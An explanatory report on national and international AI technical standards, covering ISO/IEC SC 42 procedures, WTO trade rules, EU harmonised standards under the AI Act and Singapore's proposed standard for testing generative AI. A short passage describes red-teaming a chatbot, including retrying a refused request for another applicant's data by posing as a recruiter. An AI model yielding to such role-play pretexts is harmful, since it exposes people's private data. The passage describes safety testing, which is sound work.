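# National AI standards and the prospects for shared safety practice

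## How technical standards work and what it means for them to diverge

A technical standard is a document, approved by a recognised body, that gives agreed rules, guidelines or test methods for repeated use. Standards cover the dimensions of screws and the way laboratories test pumps, for example. Over the past decade, standards bodies have begun to write them for artificial intelligence, defining for developers, auditors and regulators what counts as a well-managed or adequately tested AI system. The main international ones come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Europe, China and the United States also write their own. How closely those standards follow the international ones matters to firms that sell across borders and to governments that may want to rely on one another's safety tests.

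A firm that sells the same tool for ranking job applicants to customers in Germany, China and the United States could end up documenting it, and possibly testing it, three times. The EU's AI Act treats AI that affects access to employment as high-risk, so in Germany the firm needs a quality management system and an assessment of its product against the law. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, would not be enough, because the European Commission holds that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system in the Act. The Commission has asked for a new European standard. In China the firm has to find out whether a compulsory national standard covers any part of the tool, and which recommended standards its buyers expect. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) describes a US system in which industry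 leads on standards and government mostly convenes and takes part, so the requirements there may well come from a customer's contract, perhaps a federal agency's.

### What counts as a standard, and who writes it

ISO and IEC define a standard by its origin as well as its content. The people involved must have reached consensus, and a recognised body must have approved the result. A company's own safety policy does not meet this definition, and neither does most government guidance. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between standards and the voluntary guidelines that agencies publish.

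Trade law uses the word "standard" differently. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement), which binds WTO members, uses "standard" only for voluntary documents and calls mandatory ones "technical regulations". China uses one word for both and distinguishes them by prefix, with GB for mandatory national standards, GB/T for voluntary ones and GB/Z for technical guidance. A Chinese GB standard is therefore a technical regulation in the WTO's sense.

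Countries take part in ISO and IEC through national standards bodies, one per country, whose ties to government vary widely. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that coordinates many industry organisations. The Standardization Administration of China is a state body. Chinese ministries organise standards work in their sectors, although according to Kerry, industry does most of it. The EU also has three regional standards organisations. National bodies govern CEN and CENELEC, while ETSI's member organisations govern it directly.

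Their common forum for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which dates from 2017. ISO lists ANSI as SC 42's secretariat, and the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the WTO among its liaison organisations. Geopolitical rivals take part in the same meetings. The participating members that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed for the May plenary of SC 42's parent committee, in São Paulo, included China, Russia, India, the United States and ten EU states.

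### From proposal to published text

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC committees have worked under one rulebook. ISO (2026) told its members to expect a single, stricter timeline in place of several. Under the rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2026), a standard starts as a proposal, which a national body can make, and countries normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. Countries that have signed up for active work in the committee are its participating members, and approval requires two-thirds of those that vote. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five must also promise to provide experts.

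A working group of experts then writes a draft. Experts nominated by countries act in a personal capacity, so an engineer from a Chinese or American company does not formally speak for China or the United States. The draft goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comment, sometimes more than once, until the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and the rulebook states that sustained opposition is not a veto.

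Countries vote formally at the enquiry stage, where every national body has 12 weeks to respond. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. The quarter rule is harder to satisfy. If only thirty countries vote, all of them participating members, eight reasoned votes against will defeat a draft that the other twenty-two support. No country can block a draft alone, but a modest bloc can, and blocking another country's draft is easier than getting one's own approved. A government with unusual requirements therefore has a practical reason to write its own national standards.

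If the draft needs technical changes after the enquiry, it normally goes to a final six-week vote with the same thresholds, after which only obvious editorial errors can be corrected before ISO or IEC publishes it. The ballots and the comment period alone take 38 weeks at their default lengths. A project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months is automatically cancelled unless it obtains its one extension, of up to a year. Committees that cannot agree in time can fall back on lesser documents. A Technical Specification can contain requirements and needs only the two-thirds majority. A Technical Report needs a simple majority and contains no requirements, so a country that follows one commits to very little.

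Members of ISO and IEC may republish an international standard as their own national standard, but they are not required to, and a country that lost the vote on it can publish something else. European practice is much stricter, because a standard requested by the Commission overrides any national standards that member states had on the subject.

### How a voluntary text gains force

An international standard is not legally binding when it is published, but laws can give it legal effect, and the EU has the most elaborate way of doing this. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove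 otherwise. The Substack author adamleonsmith notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that lawyers call a standard "harmonised" from the time of the request, but that it has no special legal status until it is cited. Firms can also use any other document as evidence of compliance if they show how it addresses the legal requirements. The firm with the hiring tool could use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate this way, with more work and less certainty.

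American regulators can incorporate a standard into a rule by reference. Kerry gives the example of the Energy Department, which in 2023 adopted an ISO standard for testing industrial pumps. Chinese law allows mandatory standards for health and safety, national security, environmental security, and basic social and economic needs.

Procurement can make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice without new regulation, because suppliers without the required certificate can lose tenders. A White House circular tells US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) urges governments to prefer such standards to their own specifications when they buy, partly because this steers small suppliers, which rarely attend committee meetings, towards a common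 approach. Private buyers can also require standards in their contracts.

### Identical, modified, non-equivalent

When a country adopts an international standard as a national one, the label on the national version shows how closely the two texts match. ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005) sets the rules for these labels. The guide is still current, and its catalogue entry records that ISO and IEC confirmed it in October 2023.

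An identical adoption (marked IDT in catalogues) has the same technical content, structure and wording as the international standard, or is a faithful translation of it. The guide allows only small editorial changes, such as a decimal point for a comma, "elevators" for "lifts", or an extra annex of local advice that adds no requirements. The test is the guide's "vice versa principle", which requires that anything acceptable under the international text is acceptable under the national one and the reverse, so a firm that complies with one complies with both.

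A modified adoption (MOD) contains technical deviations from the international standard. The national body must identify and explain each one and keep the structure similar enough for easy comparison. The national text may require less than the international one, require more, change part of it, or offer an alternative of equal status. The vice versa principle therefore no longer holds, and complying with one text does not guarantee complying with the other. A firm that is already certified has to read the list of deviations to work out what its certificate still covers.

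A non-equivalent standard (NEQ) differs from the international standard in content and structure without clearly identifying the differences, or keeps only a minor part of its provisions. The guide does not count this as adoption. Even a national standard that reprints an international one in full is non-equivalent if it adds requirements without listing and explaining them.

Under the ISO/IEC guide, a national body that replaces a reference to another international standard with a reference to a non-identical domestic one has produced a modified adoption, even if it has changed nothing else. This would apply to an AI management standard that matched the ISO/IEC text but cited a different, domestic vocabulary. Small changes also add up, so two countries may each regard their edits as trivial and still find that neither accepts the other's version. The guide expects an open deviation to fade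 because people keep asking whether it is still necessary, whereas a hidden one can outlast its reasons. On that view, a non-equivalent text is worse for trade than a heavily modified one, because nobody can see which differences to negotiate.

### The trade rule and its exceptions

WTO members are not entirely free to choose among these forms. Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement covers technical regulations, which are mandatory. When a government needs one and a relevant international standard exists or is about to be finished, the government must use that standard, or the relevant parts of it, "as a basis" for the regulation. The exception is when the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Article 2.2 gives examples of legitimate objectives, including national security,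 preventing deceptive practices, and protecting health, safety and the environment.

If a regulation pursues one of those named objectives and conforms to the international standard, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade until someone shows otherwise. A code of good practice in the agreement's third annex places a similar duty to use international standards on the bodies that write voluntary standards, and it expressly lists an insufficient level of protection as one of the grounds for departing from them.

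For AI, the rule is weaker than it looks. It requires governments to use international standards only "as a basis", so a modified adoption may well satisfy it. The listed objectives cover most of what governments say they want from AI regulation, although a government that departs from an international standard must still argue that the standard would serve its objective badly. The agreement excludes specifications that governments write for their own purchasing, which fall under a separate agreement, so a state can set its own terms for the AI it buys. It also covers products but not services. A hiring tool that a company installs on its own machines is plausibly a product, but the same tool sold as a monthly subscription and run from the vendor's servers is arguably a service. Kerry notes that many countries apply the agreement's approach to standards generally, but they do so out of habit,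 and other members cannot enforce it.

### Five layers at which countries can agree or differ

Standards can diverge in vocabulary, management process, test method, pass mark, and who may do the testing, and it helps to ask about each separately. A Chinese standard classed as non-equivalent to an international one may still use the same test method, and a country that adopts an international standard as identical may also have a law that sets its own requirements.

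Definitions determine what the rules apply to. NIST lists four slightly different definitions of an AI system. The one in ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary standard, refers to human-defined objectives and includes content among the outputs. The OECD's definition also covers systems with implicit objectives. A 2020 US statute lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not content. The hiring tool is an AI system under all of these definitions, but a program that only writes text fits the 2020 wording less clearly. It is uncertain how much harm such differences do. The ICC, which dislikes fragmentation, concedes that it is unclear whether inconsistent terms lead to significantly different practice.

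The management process is how an organisation runs its work on AI, including who assesses risks, what records it keeps and how it handles complaints. ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, covers this process, and the Commission's objection to it concerns the same process. Such a standard does not measure the product, so two firms can hold the same certificate and sell hiring tools of very different quality.

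The test method is the procedure for measuring a system, including the data, the metric and the conditions. For the hiring tool, it would specify which applications to use and how to calculate the difference in shortlisting rates between men and women. NIST ranks test methods and metrics among the topics that are urgent and ready for standardisation, but considers that test datasets need more scientific work first. The lack of standard datasets is an obstacle to comparability, which means that evaluations by different parties can be read on the same scale. Two laboratories may follow the same method on different data and get results that cannot be compared.

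The pass mark is the result that counts as good enough. Suppose two countries measure the gap in shortlisting rates in the same way, but one tolerates a gap of five percentage points and the other tolerates two. More technical work will not remove that difference, because it concerns how much harm each society accepts. Under the preamble to the WTO agreement, governments may protect health, safety and the environment at the levels they consider appropriate, so long as they do not use this as disguised protectionism.

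Who may do the testing depends on which institutions a country trusts. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether a product or firm meets requirements. Accreditation formally confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do this work. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's results. Two countries can agree on everything else and each still insist on using its own laboratories, in which case a firm must pay for a second test that will probably give the same result.

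Agreement at one layer does not guarantee agreement at the next, but the layers depend on each other to some extent. A shared pass mark means little without a shared test method, and a shared test method requires terms that both sides understand the same way.

### Four positions

People who accept this description still disagree about what governments should do. Business groups such as the ICC want national and regional standards to build on ISO/IEC texts and to be identical to them wherever possible, because each deviation adds to the cost of selling abroad. The European Commission prefers international standards in principle, but thinks Europeans should write their own where an international text does not meet the AI Act's requirements.

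In a more openly competitive view, standards are a tool for gaining national advantage. NIST says it aims to make the United States "preeminent in AI technical and governance standards" and to counter the influence of adversaries, while still supporting a voluntary, industry-led system. Kerry finds a similar mix in China's strategy, which combines international cooperation with an effort to promote standards that suit Chinese interests.

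The remaining position is to agree on measurement first. Its supporters would concentrate on vocabulary and test methods and leave management rules and pass marks to each country. They argue that governments with incompatible laws can still measure AI systems in the same way. The main weakness is that common measurement requires shared test data, which are not yet ready to standardise, according to NIST's ranking.

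## The case for building on ISO/IEC standards

Business groups argue for a single international base mainly to reduce costs. An AI product usually combines a model, data and software from several companies, often in different countries, and each company needs to know what the others have already checked. The ICC argues that international standards give these companies shared expectations, and that governments can refer to the standards in their rules instead of writing their own technical requirements. It says that when governments write their own, costs rise for every firm, especially small ones.

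How much work a common base saves depends on how far national requirements overlap. Suppose the firm with the hiring tool needs 100 days to document it for each of its three markets. If 70 of those days go on tasks common to all three, a shared base cuts the total from 300 days to 160. If only 20 days are common, the total is still 260. The ICC does not estimate the overlap, so its paper is better evidence that a shared base saves work than of how much it saves. The overlap is also in dispute, since Europe's standards bodies have drafted their own quality management standard, EN 18286, alongside ISO/IEC 42001.

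*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, finds that companies are also unsure which frameworks and standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. It cites one dataset that lists more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, likewise expects convergence to lower the compliance burden on firms that operate across borders. Both the ICC and techUK represent companies that would benefit from having fewer rules to follow, though that does not make their reasoning wrong.

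### What SC 42 has written

By September 2025, SC 42 had published 40 documents and had 61 active projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had 49 participating and 26 observing members, about 15% more than a year earlier, and over 800 experts. Its own working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods, while joint groups with other committees cover subjects such as testing, health, finance and functional safety. An undated ISO page lists 59 SC 42 standards that contribute to the UN's development goals. This suggests that the committee has published more since September 2025, unless the count includes drafts.

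The argument for a common base depends mainly on three of these texts. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, supplies the vocabulary. It defines what an AI system is and describes the stages of a system's life and the roles of the organisations and people around it. In its terms, the company that sells the hiring tool is an AI provider, the employer that uses it is an AI customer, and the job applicant is an AI subject. Other SC 42 documents rely on these definitions. The committee's 2025 specification on explaining AI decisions, for example, uses the life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989. Governments that share this vocabulary can discuss what a provider should do without first having to settle who counts as the provider.

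ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on applying ISO 31000, a general risk management standard for any organisation, to AI. An organisation decides what kinds and levels of risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious each risk is, compares the results with its criteria, and then treats and monitors the risks. The hiring company might find that a model trained on past appointments ranks women lower. It could retrain the model, add human review or withdraw the feature, and then check again after each update. Because the standard contains no requirements, an auditor cannot certify a firm against it. This also makes it easy to reuse, and Chinese standards writers have taken its framework and written their own requirements.

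ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements that companies can be certified against. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) explains that SC 42 designed it to align with ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard. Companies already certified for security will recognise the steps. A company decides which of its activities the management system covers, sets a policy, assigns responsibility for it, and assesses the risks and impacts of its AI. It then operates its controls, audits itself, has senior management review the results, and corrects what has failed. An external auditor checks that the company does all this.

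An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists reference controls, which, according to the ICC, cover areas such as impact assessments, responsible design and development over a system's life, and data handling. An organisation chooses the controls that its own risk assessment calls for and checks its choice against the list for omissions. It then writes a "statement of applicability" giving its reason for including or excluding each control. If the hiring company buys its model from another developer, it might rely heavily on the controls for suppliers and exclude some of those for development.

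This flexibility lets a two-person start-up and a multinational use the same standard. It also means two certified firms may operate different controls. A buyer cannot tell which ones from the certificate alone and has to ask for the statement of applicability.

SC 42 added two supporting standards in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 is important for trade because a buyer in one country has little reason to trust a certificate from another if auditors there need less expertise or follow looser rules.

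### The Seoul Statement and smaller countries

In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, issued a joint position at a summit in Seoul. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces the text. The three bodies argue that international standards, together with conformity assessment, build trust, help systems work together across borders, improve cooperation between regulators and narrow the digital divide between countries. They commit to considering the social setting in which people use AI, studying how standards and human rights affect each other, widening participation in standards work, and working with governments and companies to train more people.

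The Seoul Statement names no standards and sets no deadlines. Since the three organisations issued it in their own names, it does not oblige any government to adopt their texts. They also have an interest in its conclusion, because they write international standards. The statement is mainly useful as a reply to people who think that engineers' committees ignore social questions. In ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), Seizo Onoe of the ITU describes standards as "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by".

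Smaller countries have a more practical reason to prefer the international committees. A small state can rarely make foreign developers follow rules that apply only in its own market. It has no vote on the standards that Europe, China or the United States write for themselves, but in SC 42 every participating country has one vote. A third of the committee's members are developing countries, and people from small or middle-sized countries run much of its work. Irish delegates lead the groups on foundations and trustworthiness, and a South African co-leads the group on language processing.

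A seat does not guarantee an independent national voice, however. David Filip, who leads the trustworthiness group for Ireland, works at Huawei's Irish research centre, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026). Faveri and colleagues list Marta Janczarski, who leads the foundations group, as a standards officer at Microsoft. ISO's rules treat experts as individuals, and the expertise is often in large companies. But a small country's influence in the committee may partly be that of a multinational with an office there.

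Attendance is also uneven. The organisers of the committee's April 2026 plenary in Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies, out of 75 members counted the previous September. Singapore used the week to train officials from other Southeast Asian countries, and ISO ran a workshop there for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. Those efforts address a weakness in the argument, since a vote is of little use to a country without the staff to read the drafts.

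### Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI

Singapore's officials regard testing as a key gap in the international framework and have tried to fill it. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the country's digital development authority, IMDA, and its enterprise agency, EnterpriseSG, presented ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming. They called it the first international standard of its kind.

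SC 42 already has a general text on testing, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which ISO (2025) published in November. It applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to choose suitable tests. Because it is meant for any kind of AI, it gives little help with testing a chatbot, whose answers can vary far more than the output of a program that sorts applications into two piles.

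The full proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, is on the website of BSI, the British national standards body. It covers systems that take a text prompt and produce text, such as chatbots, summarisers and tools that write code. It would set out requirements and guidance for assessing the quality of these systems, including their safety, and for analysing, interpreting and documenting the results.

A benchmark compares a system with a target or criteria the tester set in advance. For the hiring company's chatbot, a tester might prepare 1,000 questions from applicants, decide what counts as an unacceptable answer, and calculate how often the chatbot gives one. Another laboratory with the same questions and scoring rules can repeat the test. But the benchmark only reveals the kinds of failure its designers thought of.

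In red teaming, people or other models attack the system and adapt as they go. A tester might ask the chatbot to reveal another applicant's details, be refused, and then try again while posing as a recruiter. This can uncover failures that nobody anticipated, but the results depend heavily on the attackers' skill and persistence. The proposal treats the two methods as complementary and would explain the strengths and limits of each. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and excludes data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model).

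This should be done internationally because testing methods are now fragmented. Suppose a laboratory in Singapore reports that attackers broke through a chatbot's safeguards in 2% of attempts, and a laboratory in Germany reports 20% for a rival product. The rival may be worse, or the German team may have had better attackers, more time or a stricter definition of failure. A customer cannot tell which, and a regulator who receives the Singaporean report has good reason to order a new test. If both laboratories planned, scored and documented their work in the same way, the customer could at least see where the difference came from. The BSI text cites joint tests by government AI safety institutes as examples of the practice it would build on.

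The drafters deliberately left out quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This will make agreement easier and spare the committee from revising the text whenever testing becomes cheaper, but it also limits how comparable the results will be. Suppose two laboratories each find no failures, one after 50 independent prompts and the other after 5,000. At the 95% confidence level, the smaller test is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, while the larger one rules out anything above about 0.06%. Both laboratories could follow the standard and report "no failures found". Good documentation would include the sample sizes, but a reader would have to look for them. Red-teaming results are even harder to interpret because successive attacks are not independent.

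The project was older than Singapore's April 2026 announcement suggested. The ballot on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. DIN, the German standards body, gives 12 September 2025 as the project's start date in *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. In June 2026, ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, which means that the committee has registered it. ISO noted that a working group had prepared a draft, but the draft had not reached the committee's formal comment stage.

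The document will be a Technical Specification, which is easier to pass by vote than a full standard. Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI governance for the Singaporean government, hoped to take the work on testing methods through ISO within a year, according to the account of a February 2026 panel in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026).

### Process rules without pass marks

A buyer cannot learn from most of these texts whether a product is safe enough. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its risks but lets the company decide how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC 42119-8 would cover how to run a test, but not what failure rate should keep a chatbot off the market. On the panel in February 2026, Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, said that the question of what is "good enough" keeps coming up and that industry cannot settle it alone.

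Supporters of an international base can answer that agreement is possible only because the standards set no pass marks. Governments differ on how much harm they will tolerate, and a draft that fixed one level for everybody would probably attract enough negative votes to fail. With a common method, each government can set its own limit and still interpret the others' results. SC 42 is also working on how to certify AI systems as well as the firms that make them. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) records the committee's support for a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. A certification scheme could combine a shared test with a pass mark that a regulator or an industry chooses.

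Building on ISO/IEC standards works well for vocabulary and management, but for product safety it depends on test methods that are mostly unfinished. SC 42 has published some technical work, such as methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks and for reducing bias in some kinds of machine learning, but it has not finished an equivalent for chatbot safety. Until it does, a country that adopts the international texts will know that a developer has a sound process but will still have to test the product some other way.

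### Slow committees and fast models

International consensus takes years, while developers release new models every few months. SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019 and approved the project a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ISO and IEC published the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, more than three years after that. Updating the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has also been slow. In an April 2024 resolution, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed 36 months for an amendment that adds terms for generative AI, with a target publication date of 26 October 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT.

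When standards that laws depend on are late, something else has to take their place. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind complained on the February panel that regulators had already referred to standards that did not exist. In the EU, a code of practice for general-purpose AI models is filling in until formal standards are ready, so companies may have built their compliance around the code by the time an international standard arrives.

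The ICC admits that standards work often moves more slowly than the technology, but says standards can still be more responsive than regulation. Singapore's officials want this work to start earlier and move faster. Ng Cher Pong, who heads the country's digital authority, warns that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*).

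Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives a more substantial reply by separating standards for processes from particular evaluations. A requirement to identify risks before release and record who approved the release will make sense for almost any future model, whereas a set of test questions may be useless within months. On this view, the slow procedure should produce the lasting rules, and faster-moving groups should keep the tests up to date.

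The distinction works well for ISO/IEC 42001 but badly for some of SC 42's newer work. ISO/IEC 42119-8 falls between the two kinds, because it would standardise how to test but leave the test questions to others. Its scope is also tied to one type of product, systems that answer in text, and by the time it is published many customers may be buying agents that operate other software. Under the committee's 2025 plan, its applications group is to identify possible projects on AI agents only on a 36-month horizon.

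### Adoption without legal force

A country can publish an ISO/IEC text as its own national standard and change nothing else. IMDA's list of Singapore's national standards includes SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024, the local edition of the management standard, but publication does not oblige companies to follow it. The ICC accepts that ISO standards also remain voluntary in the EU unless the European standards bodies take them up. A count of countries that have adopted a text can therefore make practice look more uniform than it is.

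Supporters reply that customers can impose a standard without any law. Fu (2026), in *Speech by Minister-in-charge of Trade Relations Grace Fu*, described how Rolls-Royce's operation in Singapore requires its suppliers to meet accredited standards for calibration and testing, which spreads those standards to smaller firms. Banks or hospitals could likewise ask their AI vendors for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Choy Sauw Kook, the head of quality and standards at Enterprise Singapore, told the April 2026 plenary that adoption depends on "credible testing, certification and accreditation". Her agency runs an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001. Widespread voluntary use also gives a legislature an established standard to refer to later, with auditors and experienced firms already in place.

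It is less clear whether this route is cheap for small firms. They have to pay for audits, and often for the documents too. ISO sells its overview of AI testing, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, for 159 Swiss francs, whereas NIST gives away its framework for managing AI risk. SC 42 recognised the problem in 2023, when it supported making its vocabulary standard free. The ICC itself reports that many organisations struggle to adopt AI standards because they lack awareness, expertise or clear regulation.

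Commercial pressure to adopt a standard also depends on who the customers are. A hospital can refuse to sign a contract until its supplier produces a certificate. People who download a free chatbot will probably never ask for one, so a developer that mostly serves such users can ignore a voluntary standard and lose little business.

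## The European case for standards written to fit the law

The EU can give a standard legal force, which an ISO/IEC standard lacks on publication. Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems. Among other things, it requires their providers (the companies that put them on the market or into service) to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow human oversight, but it does not give the technical details of how to do so. The European argument for separate standards begins with the point that a standard must cover what the law requires if following it is to count as evidence that a company has obeyed the law.

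### From request to legal effect

The process begins when the European Commission sends the standards organisations a formal request naming the legal requirements the standards should cover. It made its first request on AI in May 2023, well before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matched the final text. The Commission lists ten subjects: risk management, data governance and quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

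CEN and CENELEC write the texts in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not vote or write any of the text. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials had registered as observers and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the links between the standards, and the structure and scope of the texts.

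A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment. A formal vote normally follows. Once a standard passes, every member of CEN and CENELEC must publish it unaltered as a national standard. The members come from 34 countries, according to the draft reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the quality management standard. Seven of these countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, are outside the EU, so their national catalogues will contain a standard written for a law their parliaments did not pass. In the UK, BSI already offers the quality management standard as BS EN 18286:2026.

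At this point the standard is still a voluntary document. The Commission checks it against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text must not leave room for arbitrary choices or interpret the law, and its tests must be reproducible. If the standard meets them, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal through an implementing decision, and the presumption of conformity takes effect. As the Commission noted in its request, Article 40 of the Act limits the presumption to the requirements that the cited standard covers. An annex to each standard therefore shows which clause deals with which article.

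The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If the standards bodies deliver nothing suitable, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage but might publish guidance to fill the gap.

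For the company with the hiring tool, the presumption would matter mostly in a dispute. adamleonsmith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, while some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The company would therefore declare its own conformity. If a national authority later questioned its quality management, the company could point to the cited standard, and the authority would have to prove a breach.

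### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

ISO/IEC 42001 was already available when JTC 21 began its own quality management standard in October 2024, and accepting it would have saved the committee much work. But the Commission had assessed it against Article 17, the part of the Act that requires a quality management system, and ruled it unsuitable. The Commission told the Ombudsman of "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the aims of their management systems.

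The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, gives a fuller explanation in its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. Suppose the hiring tool ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men. A company considering its own objectives might judge the risks of a lawsuit and lost customers to be small, and accept the problem. Under the Act, the company has to start by considering the harm to the women.

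This contrast is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 also makes a company assess how its AI affects individuals and society. A conscientious company would therefore notice the harm to applicants under either text. The texts differ in how the company must respond, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets it set its own criteria for acceptable risk and choose its own controls.

That freedom is a stronger reason for the Commission's decision. According to adamleonsmith, a harmonised standard may not let the provider make arbitrary decisions, and selecting controls from a list, as in ISO/IEC 42001, counts as one. The rule makes sense because companies that comply with a cited standard gain legal protection. If the Commission cited a standard that let one company exclude a control on data quality, that company would have the same protection as one that kept the control, and an authority challenging the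 exclusion would have to argue against a document the Commission had approved.

The Joint Research Centre also points out that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, which rules out the risk management standard ISO/IEC 23894.

Europe objects to only some of SC 42's work. The Joint Research Centre thought that ISO/IEC work on transparency could be a solid foundation, that some published work on robustness was usable, and that parts of the ISO/IEC 27000 security family would apply to AI. It saw the largest gaps in risk management and data governance, where almost every clause is affected by whose interests the standard protects.

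### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause

The European alternative is EN 18286:2026, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents as the first standard published in support of the Act. Three BSI specialists compare the two standards in detail in a webinar, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026). BSI sells certification and training, so it gains if companies want both standards. The specialists made the comparison in July 2026, shortly before EN 18286 was published. The table below gives their findings with clause numbers from the October 2025 draft, some of which may have changed.

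| Subject | EN 18286 (draft) | ISO/IEC 42001 | How far they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and interested parties | 4.1–4.3 | 4 | Closely, but the scope works differently |
| Strategy for complying with the law | 4.4 | None | No match |
| Documented information | 4.5 | 7.5 | Closely |
| Management responsibility | 5 | 5 | Closely |
| Planning | 6 | 6 | Closely |
| Resources and competence | 7.1, 7.2 | 7 | Closely |
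| Contact with authorities | 7.3 | None | No match |
| Design, verification and validation | 8.3, 8.4 | Requirements for processes, selectable controls | Partly |
| Data management | 8.5 | Selectable controls in Annex A.7 | Partly |
| Post-market monitoring | 9.4 | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Weakly |
| Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | None | No match |
| Performance evaluation and improvement | 10 | 9, 10 | Closely |

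An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether an organisation governs its development and use of AI responsibly, while one using EN 18286 checks whether a provider's quality system ensures that each AI system complies with the Act, from first idea to retirement. If the hiring company sold twelve AI products and only the hiring tool and a staff appraisal tool were high-risk, its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could cover its management of all twelve. Its EN 18286 system could cover just the two high-risk tools, but the company would need separate evidence for each, including its requirements, test results and records of problems in use.

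They also define quality differently. In ISO 9000, the general vocabulary for quality management, quality is the degree to which something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. EN 18286 defines it as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that screens applicants quickly might please employers, but if it discriminates illegally, its quality under EN 18286 is poor.

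The requirements missing from ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concern a company's dealings with the state and with its products after sale. Article 17 requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, which covers the route to conformity assessment and the handling of later modifications. The hiring company's strategy would record, among other things, that it may assess itself, which standards it relies on for each article, and how it will decide whether a new model changes the product enough to need reassessment. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent requirement because SC 42 wrote it for organisations in many countries with different laws.

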